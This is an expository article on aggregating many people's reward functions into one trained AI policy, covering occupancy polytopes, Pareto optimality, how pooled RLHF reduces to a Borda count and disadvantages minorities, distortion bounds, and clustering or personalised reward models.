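# Aggregating Many People's Reward Functions into One Trained Policy

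## What does it mean to train one policy on many people's rewards?

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing a single policy, or rule of behaviour, for an AI system when the people it serves want different things from it. It draws on two older fields, reinforcement learning and social choice theory. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies programs that act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to increase it. Social choice theory studies voting and other ways for a group to reach one decision. Textbook reinforcement learning has a single reward function, so the goal is not in dispute. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) instead consider people who share one environment but have different reward functions, reflecting their values, priorities or beliefs, and who therefore prefer different policies.

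The same situation arises when developers train a chatbot on human judgements. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) have one model write film reviews for two groups. The majority wants positive sentiment and hardly cares about length, while the minority wants short reviews and hardly cares about sentiment.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states the system can be in, a finite set of actions, a transition rule $P(s,a,s')$ and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The transition rule gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before. With $n$ people there are $n$ reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$ over the same states, actions and transitions.

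A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives, for each state, the probability of each action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one may randomise. Person $i$'s return is the expected total reward that the policy earns under $R_i$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J_i(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

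The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only rescales the sum, so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1. Some papers replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. Person $i$ prefers one policy to another exactly when the first has the higher $J_i$.

### The occupancy polytope

Policies are awkward to compare directly, because a change of action in one state alters how often the system reaches all the others. The usual remedy is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure is

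$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s)\,\pi(a\mid s),$$

the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. As Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, put it, the formula averages over time with a geometric distribution: stop the process at a random moment, earlier moments being likelier, and $\omega_\pi(s,a)$ is the chance of catching the system in $s$ doing $a$.

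Which tables of numbers $\omega$ can a policy produce? Exactly those that satisfy

$$\omega(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_a \omega(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s',a',s)\,\omega(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The equation is a piece of bookkeeping. The left side is the time spent in $s$. The first term on the right is the part due to starting there. Every other visit to $s$ comes from some state $s'$ and action $a'$ one step earlier, and the extra step costs a factor $\gamma$. Summing the equation over all states shows that the entries of $\omega$ add up to 1. In the average-reward version the starting term disappears, $\gamma$ becomes 1, and the requirement that the entries sum to 1 has to go in as a separate constraint.

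These conditions are all linear, so their solutions form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. It is called the occupancy polytope. Each point $\omega$ in it gives a policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\omega(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\omega(s,a')$. In a state that the system never visits, the denominator is zero and any choice of action will do; Alamdari and colleagues pick one uniformly at random.

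A small example shows why the change of coordinates is useful. Two people share an office radio with two stations. The radio starts on station 1, each hour the system either keeps the station or switches, and $\gamma=0.5$. The first person gets a reward of 1 for each hour of station 1, and the second gets the same for station 2. "Always keep" gives returns (1, 0), and "switch to station 2, then keep" gives (0.5, 0.5). The point halfway between is (0.75, 0.25). Averaging the two occupancy measures and dividing as above yields a policy that reaches this point by switching away from station 1 with probability one third. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a switching probability of one half and returns of (2/3, 1/3), because returns are linear in the occupancy measure but generally not in the action probabilities.

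The return is just as simple in these coordinates. Swapping the order of the sums in the definition of $J_i$ gives

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\omega_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a),$$

the dot product of the occupancy measure with the reward function. Finding the best policy for one person therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, a linear programme, which standard software solves. Each of the $n$ people contributes one such linear function. Put their returns side by side as a point $(J_1,\dots,J_n)$, and the set of points that some policy attains is a linear image of the occupancy polytope, hence itself a convex polytope.

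Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that deterministic policies attain every corner of this polytope, provided that the process can start in any state. A counting argument in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows why for the average-reward version. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $SA$ unknowns but only $S$ independent equations. A corner needs $SA$ independent constraints to hold exactly, so at least $S(A-1)$ of the unknowns must be zero. That leaves at most $S$ nonzero unknowns, so if the system visits every state, the policy uses exactly one action in each.

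The polytope is also a compact way to represent a very large set of policies. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, about a trillion, and infinitely many stochastic ones, but each occupancy measure is a list of 80 numbers.

### Pareto optimality

With one reward function there is a best return, but with several there is usually no policy that is best for everyone. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason research on multiple objectives aims for the weaker goal of Pareto optimality. One policy dominates another if it gives every person at least as high a return and at least one person a higher one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of returns of all such policies.

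The Pareto front lies on the boundary of the polytope of attainable returns. With two reward functions, it is a chain of straight segments joined at corners. With three or more, it also includes flat faces, and the corners alone no longer determine which faces belong to it. Li and colleagues show that neighbouring corners on the front almost always come from deterministic policies that differ in a single state, so they can trace the front from one corner to the next when the environment is small and fully known.

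Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. It excludes only policies that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. A policy that gives one person the highest return they could have and leaves everyone else with almost nothing can still be Pareto optimal. Choosing among the Pareto-optimal policies requires a further rule, and social choice theory addresses the disagreement over which rule to use.

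### Fine-tuning a language model as a one-step problem

A language model fits the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the policy is the model's probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. Many methods treat prompts as independent, so the model's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). This setting is a contextual bandit. Setting $\gamma=0$ in the occupancy constraints reduces the equation to $\sum_y\omega(x,y)=\mu(x)$, so the policy determines only how each prompt's probability is divided among its possible responses.

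So the geometry gets easier, but the number of actions becomes enormous. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 write continuations only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{113}$ such continuations. That polytope is too large to write out, so researchers who want the trade-offs for a language model have to approximate the front by training or combining actual models.

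Nobody can write out the reward function either. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores to texts, and asked them instead to pick the best of four. A reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, then learns from the choices. The common assumption linking choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which for two responses reads

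$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 0.4 gives the higher-reward response a 60% chance, and a gap of 1 gives it 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Since the formula contains only the difference between two rewards, comparisons can't determine their absolute levels. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves each probability the same.

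The formula treats inconsistent choices as noise around one underlying reward, but some of the inconsistency is disagreement between people. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. They still fitted a single reward model to the labels. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model $r_i$ for each person or group, which is also possible from comparisons if one knows, or can infer, who made them.

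Training then changes the language model so that it earns more reward, with a brake. The model before this stage is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Ziegler and colleagues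 found that letting the model move further from its starting point earned more reward but produced less natural text.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. Substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, and for any policy $\pi$ it becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its highest, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

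The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, worth 1, 0 and 0.6 to one person, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33. With $\beta=0.1$, the first answer gets 0.98 and the second almost nothing. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy could produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this limit in general. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

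Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, just as it leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged. The level of the rewards is therefore irrelevant for one person, but it can matter when a formula weighs one person's rewards against another's. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the algorithms in common use optimise stand-ins for this objective, so a trained model only approximates $\pi^*$. Theorems about the exact optimum can guide real fine-tuning, but they don't guarantee its results.

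### Ten people and three answers

A simple case of conflict has one prompt, ten people and three possible answers, a, b and c. Seven of the people, group M, agree with each other, and so do the other three, group N, but the two groups disagree.

| Answer | Value to each of the seven in M | Value to each of the three in N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each group's favourite is the other's least favourite, and c is everybody's second choice. Because returns are expected values, the 0.6 has a definite meaning for each person taken alone. Someone in M, for example, is indifferent between c for certain and a 60% chance of a with a 40% chance of b. But we can't tell from the table whether 0.6 represents as much satisfaction for someone in M as for someone in N.

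A policy here is three probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ that add up to 1. We leave out the KL penalty, so the policy may mix the answers in any proportion. Each member of M has the return $p_a+0.6\,p_c$, and each member of N has $p_b+0.6\,p_c$. Everyone within a group has the same return, so two dimensions are enough to show the returns of all ten people. The attainable pairs (M's return, N's return) fill a triangle with corners a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.6).

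```
N's return
 1.0  b
 0.8  |     .  *
 0.6  |           .     c
 0.4  |                 .   *
 0.2  |                       . *
 0.0  +-----------------------------a
      0     0.2   0.4   0.6   0.8   1.0   M's return
```

The dots mark the side of the triangle where the policy mixes only a and b. The stars mark the Pareto front, which runs from a through c to b. No policy that gives both a and b some probability is on the front. If we move a small probability $\varepsilon$ from each of them to c, each group loses $\varepsilon$ and gains $1.2\varepsilon$, so both are better off. For instance, a coin flip between a and b gives (0.5, 0.5), while always answering c gives (0.6, 0.6).

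The trade-off along the front changes at c. From a to c, each member of M loses 0.4 for every 0.6 that each member of N gains. From c to b, each member of M loses 0.6 for every 0.4 that each member of N gains. The triangle doesn't depend on the group sizes, and would be the same with five people on each side or with ninety-nine against one. The aggregation rule determines whether seven people should count for more than three, and by how much. Possible rules include adding up the rewards, protecting the worse-off group, multiplying the returns and holding a vote, and they do not all lead to the same point.

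## What does ordinary preference training do when people disagree?

Chatbots are usually trained on human judgements with pooled RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which everyone's comparisons train a single reward model. Because that model gives each response one score, fitting it to conflicting judgements settles the disagreements, even though the training objective contains no rule for doing so.

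### Averaging the labellers

Suppose that group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons, and that its members prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_u(y_1\succ y_2)$. In the mixed data, $y_1$ wins with frequency

$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u(y_1\succ y_2).$$

Chakraborty and colleagues write out the reward model's loss group by group and show that it depends on the comparisons only through these mixed frequencies, so who made a comparison has no effect on the fit.

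In the example with ten people and three answers, suppose that everyone always picks the answer they value more and that each pair of answers comes up equally often. All seven members of M prefer a to b and all three members of N prefer b to a, so a beats b in $0.7\times1+0.3\times0=70\%$ of comparisons. Similarly, a beats c 70% of the time, and c beats b 70% of the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the fitted model reproduces these averages. This is true only if a single reward function can produce them, and here none can. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 7 to 3 for a over c and 7 to 3 for c over b imply odds of 49 to 9 for a over b, or 84% rather than 70%. The best fit has rewards of about 0.58 for a, 0 for c and −0.58 for b. It predicts that a beats b 76% of the time, and that a beats c and c beats b 64% of the time each.

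### Why the ranking is a Borda count

Although the fit gets every pair wrong, it gets each answer's overall record right. For a, the predictions average $(76+64)/2=70\%$, exactly the share of comparisons that a won. This is a general property of the best fit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, derive it by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward to zero, which gives

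$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y\succ z)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $z$ is a random response from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. The left side is the win rate the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is $y$'s actual win rate. Since the left side strictly increases with $r(y)$, a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward.

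The right side is the response's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) with restating the result for RLHF. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real reward model has to generalise from sparse data, so it follows the Borda order only roughly.

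In the example, the Borda scores are 70% for a, 50% for c and 30% for b. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy gives answer a 99.7% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it always gives answer a, and each member of N gets a return of 0.

Borda doesn't always pick the majority's favourite, though. Suppose the ten people split six to four, with the six ranking a first, c second and b last, and the four ranking c first, b second and a last. Answer a wins 60% of its comparisons. The compromise answer c loses to a by 60 to 40 but beats b unanimously, so it wins 70%, and training favours c. Halpern and colleagues say this rewards broad acceptability over strong support, and they report the standard complaint that it favours bland answers.

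The outcome also depends on which responses the labellers saw. In the six-to-four case, c comes out ahead of a only if b makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, because c's lead comes from its comparisons with b. The winner can therefore change even if nobody's opinion of a or c does. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with generated text, because a model can produce many paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases then influences the rewards.

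Before fitting a model, many developers replace each set of labels with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this preprocessing makes the ranking follow the Copeland rule, which orders responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the six-to-four case, a beats both rivals and comes first. Taking a majority vote while cleaning the data therefore decides whose preferences prevail.

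### What a minority loses

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect of disagreement on a reward model, using annotators simulated by GPT-4. One group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. With equal groups, the pooled reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At two to one, it predicted 73% of the majority's choices and 49% of the minority's, and at ten to one, 72% and 42%, where guessing at random would give 50%. The two groups' instructions were nearly opposite, so this is a severe test, and real groups may agree much more.

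They also prove a lower bound on the loss. Group $u$'s alignment gap is the value of the KL-penalised objective, under the group's own rewards, at the policy that is best for the group, minus its value at the policy that pooled RLHF produces. The theorem states that

$$\text{gap}_u\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

- $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons, so the bound rises as the group shrinks.
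- $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between the choice probabilities of group $u$ and those of some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any remaining group.
- $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, so a weaker penalty raises this part of the bound.
- $L$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is a floor under the probability that the policies give to any response.
- $D$ and $\lambda$ describe the features from which the reward model computes its scores. $D$ caps their size, and $\lambda$ is small when some of them are nearly redundant.

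The proof assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, that data are unlimited, that the pooled model matches the averaged choice probabilities exactly, and that one group is uniquely the most distant. It also contains errors. When it combines its steps, it omits the normalising constants $Z(x)$ of the two policies and leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ and $L$ unsquared when both should be squared. Squaring them makes the bound smaller. The qualitative claim doesn't need these assumptions or the bound. The KL-penalised objective has a single optimum, so a group loses something whenever pooled training leads to any policy other than that group's own best.

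The bound is least informative where the harm is greatest. In the ten-person example with $\beta=0.1$, the pooled policy gives b a probability of about 0.00001, so $L$ is at least 100,000. With one feature per answer, the bound is then close to zero, even though each member of N has lost almost everything.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result, which is a strong term for it. The theorem compares the pooled policy with a policy made for one group alone. If two groups want different things, any single policy falls short of that standard for at least one of them, including the max-min policy that the same paper proposes. No point in the triangle of attainable returns gives both M and N a return of 1. The theorem therefore shows that a distinctive group does worse under pooling than under its own policy, but it doesn't show whether another single policy would be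 a better compromise.

### A randomly drawn labeller

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, arrive at a description of pooled RLHF that seems to conflict with the outcome above. In their model, each question offers two responses. A list of numbers, the features, describes each response, and person $n$ values a response at the sum of its features weighted by a personal list $\theta_n$. Write $\alpha_z$ for the features of the first response to question $z$ minus those of the second. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$, and its impact vector is

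$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Each question contributes its feature difference to the impact vector $\psi(\theta)$, multiplied by how far the model's choice probability is from one half. For example, the entry for length is negative if the model tends to pick the shorter response. Person $n$'s gain over a model that chooses by coin flip is then $\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta)$. Everyone's welfare is linear in the impact vector, just as returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and the impacts that models can attain fill the interior of a polytope.

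For pooled training, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

$$\psi(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z(\mu_z-\tfrac12)\big],$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted set of weights and $\mu_z$ is the share of labels that favour the first response. The right side is also the impact of a simple lottery: for each question, draw a labeller at random and do what that person would choose. In expected welfare, the fitted model and the lottery are equivalent for everyone. The proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, just as the Borda result does. Give each response a feature of its own, and the equation again says that predicted wins equal actual wins. The result requires linear utilities, and it requires the questions in deployment to have the same distribution as those in training.

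The ten-person example satisfies the identity exactly if each question offers two of the three answers and all pairs are equally likely. The fitted model picks a over b 76% of the time, while a randomly chosen labeller does so 70% of the time. They differ on individual questions, but averaged over all questions, both give each member of M a return of 0.67 and each member of N a return of 0.40. N's return falls from 0.40 to 0 because of what happens after the reward model is fitted.

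| How the model answers | M's average return | N's average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip between the two answers offered | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Samples with the fitted probabilities, or follows a random labeller | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Always picks the higher-scoring of the two | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Chooses freely among all three and maximises reward | 1 | 0 |

The equivalence applies to the second row, where the model's answers are as divided as its labellers. Maximising the reward makes them less divided when $\beta$ is below 1. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies their reward gap by $1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ the fitted probabilities are unchanged, and with $\beta=0.1$ a 64% preference becomes 99.7%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that as the weights grow without limit, the model always picks the response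 with the higher score, which gives the third row. A chatbot can write any answer rather than choosing between two, so it ends up in the fourth row. Labelling alone leaves N with some influence, but the optimiser removes it.

Even the lottery can leave people worse off than a coin flip would, as it does N. In a dataset of chatbot preferences from 2,387 annotators, Wojtowicz and colleagues found people who were worse off than under a coin flip, both with simulated pooled RLHF and with the model that had the highest total welfare.

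### How far below the best average?

A policy that fails a minority could still be the best on average. In the ten-person table, a is worth 0.7 to the average person and c is worth 0.6, so pooled RLHF picks the better of the two if everyone's rewards are on one scale. If c were worth 0.8 to everyone instead of 0.6, it would be the best answer on average. But each person would still rank the answers in the same order, so their comparisons would not change and training would still end at a.

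*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss by distortion, which is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility the trained policy reaches. With c at 0.8, the distortion is $0.8/0.7$, or about 1.14. The paper defines a method's distortion as its worst case over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1.

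Their labellers are not perfectly consistent. A person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\kappa$ is the precision of the choices. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient.) The inconsistency is useful because people choose less consistently when they care less about the difference. If the ten people choose with $\kappa=1$ and c is worth 0.8, then c wins 57% of its comparisons and a wins 54%, so training moves to c, the better answer.

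Some loss remains even with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all others at some tiny amount. If $\kappa=5$ and that amount is 0.01, a minority of about 2.5% makes every answer win exactly half of its comparisons. The data then don't distinguish the minority's answer from the others, although it is worth 2.5 times as much to the average person as any other. This happens because $\sigma$ flattens as it approaches 1, so a strong preference moves the choice probability by less than its strength warrants.

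Their bounds for large $\kappa$ are as follows. The KL limit in the last column caps how far the policy may move from the reference policy. They prove that this limit is equivalent to the usual penalty.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about $\kappa/2$ | at least about $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
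| Pooled RLHF | between about $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$ | at least exponential in $\kappa$ |

Nash learning uses no reward model and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. It has the best possible guarantee. Pooled RLHF's guarantee is decent without the KL limit but very poor with it.

Ordinary preference training fails badly in some carefully constructed cases. Let $\kappa=10$. Almost everybody values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but three people in ten thousand value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The comparison data contain c some 22,000 times as often as a or b, while the reference policy splits its probability between a and b and has practically no chance of producing c. Nearly all the evidence about a and b therefore comes from comparisons with c, which both almost always lose. The few people who prefer b make it lose slightly less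 often than a, so b gets the higher reward. The KL limit keeps the policy from reaching c but lets it move freely between a and b, so it moves to b, even though a's average value across people is about 330 times as high.

This example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model tends to write. If the compared responses had come from the reference policy, nearly all comparisons would have been between a and b, a would have won 73% of them, and training would have chosen a. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how bad pooled RLHF can be without the mismatch, a case for which they know only the lower bound of about $\kappa$.

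*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so this is more a revision than a dispute. The paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts rewards off at fixed limits, and focuses on that mismatch between the training comparisons and the model's own outputs. Clipping could help in the example above. The rewards of a and b are both far below that of c, so a floor set above them would make them equal. The policy would then stay at half a and half b, which is worth half as much as a alone and far more than b.

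The two analyses therefore differ less in their mathematics than in their assumptions about real training. The mismatch should be small in the standard pipeline that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, where the model itself generates the pairs that people compare, but it could be large if a developer reuses comparisons of other models' responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues supply some evidence on how often the worst cases arise. When labellers are consistent, pooled RLHF approaches a lottery in which one randomly chosen person's ideal model decides, and this lottery also has unbounded distortion in theory. On their four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best attainable welfare, because minorities with strong preferences rarely faced majorities with weak preferences for the opposite.

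## Where do separate reward functions come from, and can they be compared?

The simplest way to obtain separate reward functions is to group labellers by recorded traits, such as age, gender or country, and train one reward model on each group's comparisons. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may have too little data to train on.

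Sorting people also requires a record of who made each comparison, because different populations can produce the same data. In the ten-person example, a beats b, a beats c and c beats b, each in 70% of comparisons. The original population, in which seven people rank the answers a, c, b and three rank them b, c, a, produces these figures. A population in which four people rank them a, c, b, three rank them a, b, c and three rank them c, b, a produces the same figures, although b is the favourite of three people in the original population and of nobody in this one.

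The 2025 paper therefore looks for a small weighted set of reward functions instead of trying to recover the real groups. For every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one response higher should match the share of people who prefer it. A set of roughly $1/\varepsilon$ functions is enough to bring the average squared error down to $\varepsilon$. Both populations above match these shares exactly, so the functions in such a set need not describe anyone who exists.

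### Clustering people by expectation-maximisation

If the data do record who made each comparison, an algorithm can find the groups. Expectation-maximisation is a general method for fitting a model when part of the relevant information is missing, here each person's group. It alternates between guessing the missing part and refitting the model. Chakraborty and colleagues use this version:

1. Choose the number of groups, and start with a different reward model for each.
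2. Take one person's comparisons. For each reward model, multiply together the Bradley-Terry probabilities that it gives to the choices this person made. Assign the person to the model with the highest product, and do the same for everyone else.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process converges.

Suppose the first model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.224 and 0.162, so the person joins the first group. The textbook form of the method would split this person's data between the models, about 58% to 42% if the groups are the same size. The all-or-nothing version is simpler, but it treats borderline people as full members of one group.

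Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 labellers simulated by GPT-4, split evenly between two groups, and repeated the test on three datasets. By the fourth iteration, it had sorted every labeller correctly. The test was easy because the researchers knew there were two groups and prompted GPT-4 with each group's preferences. Real labellers may not fall into distinct groups, but the algorithm will still return the specified number of groups.

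Clustering also helps when each person has given little feedback, because it pools data from similar people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests a method that jointly refines groups and reward models against baselines that fit each person's data separately and then cluster. The joint method sorted people into groups better, and kept its advantage as the number of groups grew. The paper calls it novel, although the algorithm above already alternates the same two steps.

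### A reward function for each person

The alternative to groups is a reward function for every individual. Nobody makes enough comparisons to train a whole network, so the usual solution is to share most of the model. *LoRe* (2025) does this with a reward of the form

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}\,V\,w_u.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that a pretrained model produces to represent the response. Everyone shares the matrix $V$, whose $K$ columns are directions in which responses can be better or worse. Only the $K$ weights in $w_u$ are specific to person $u$, and they give the importance of each direction to that person. If $d$ is 4,096 and $K$ is 8, a new person adds 8 unknowns instead of 4,096. Clustering is the special case in which each person puts all their weight on one column.

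*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly separates shared parameters from personal ones. People don't need to state their criteria, because the model learns the shared features from their choices between pairs of responses. The approach assumes that a few features capture most disagreement. If someone cares about something outside those features, the model fits them poorly however many comparisons they make.

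Even a few personal parameters are hard to estimate from a handful of judgements. Shrinkage, a standard statistical remedy, pulls each person's estimate towards the population average, and pulls harder when the person has supplied less data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, applies it to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Raj trains one reward model $\hat r$ on everyone's preferences and then models person $j$'s score for reply $i$ as

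$$s_{ji}=\alpha_j\,\hat r(x_{ji})+\delta_j+\text{noise}.$$

The offset $\delta_j$ is the person's baseline score, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points they add per unit of reward. Raj fits both for each person separately, then moves the slope to

$$\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}}=\rho_j\,\alpha_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\rho_j)\,\alpha^{\text{average}},\qquad \rho_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_j},$$

and does the same for the offset. The variance $\tau^2$ measures how much slopes really differ between people, and $v_j$ measures the uncertainty in this person's own estimate. When the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average. Raj tested the method on held-out scores from 1,394 people who had each given at least six ratings.

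| Prediction of a person's scores | Root-mean-square error, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Shared reward model, uncalibrated | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 |
| Personal slope and offset | 23.73 |
| Personal slope and offset, shrunk | 23.33 |

The last row is 8.58% better than the second. Shrinking only the offset achieves most of that gain (7.46%), while shrinking only the slope achieves 0.74%. Shrinkage matters more when people have given few ratings. Unshrunk personal fits need about 20 ratings to match the single fit for everybody, and shrunk ones need 5, though they are worse at around 3. Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people, and it pulls hardest on those with the fewest ratings, so Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters. On another dataset, the method made predictions much worse with two of four base models.

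A more basic limitation of PEBS as a source of reward functions to aggregate is that it ranks responses in the same order for almost everyone. For each person, it multiplies one shared reward by a slope and adds a constant, and the slope was positive for all but one of the 1,394 people. Without a KL penalty, everyone with a positive slope also has the same best policy. Raj proves that positive slopes can't change how accurately the method predicts which of two replies a person prefers, and accuracy stayed at 68.34%. In the ten-person example, PEBS would give M and N the same favourite answer. It corrects for how people use a rating scale, but conflict between people has to come from something like the personal weights in $w_u$.

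Raj also checked whether demographic groups could replace the personal fits. Of six recorded traits, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. This result is about scoring habits, so people's traits could still predict which answers they prefer.

### What can choices reveal?

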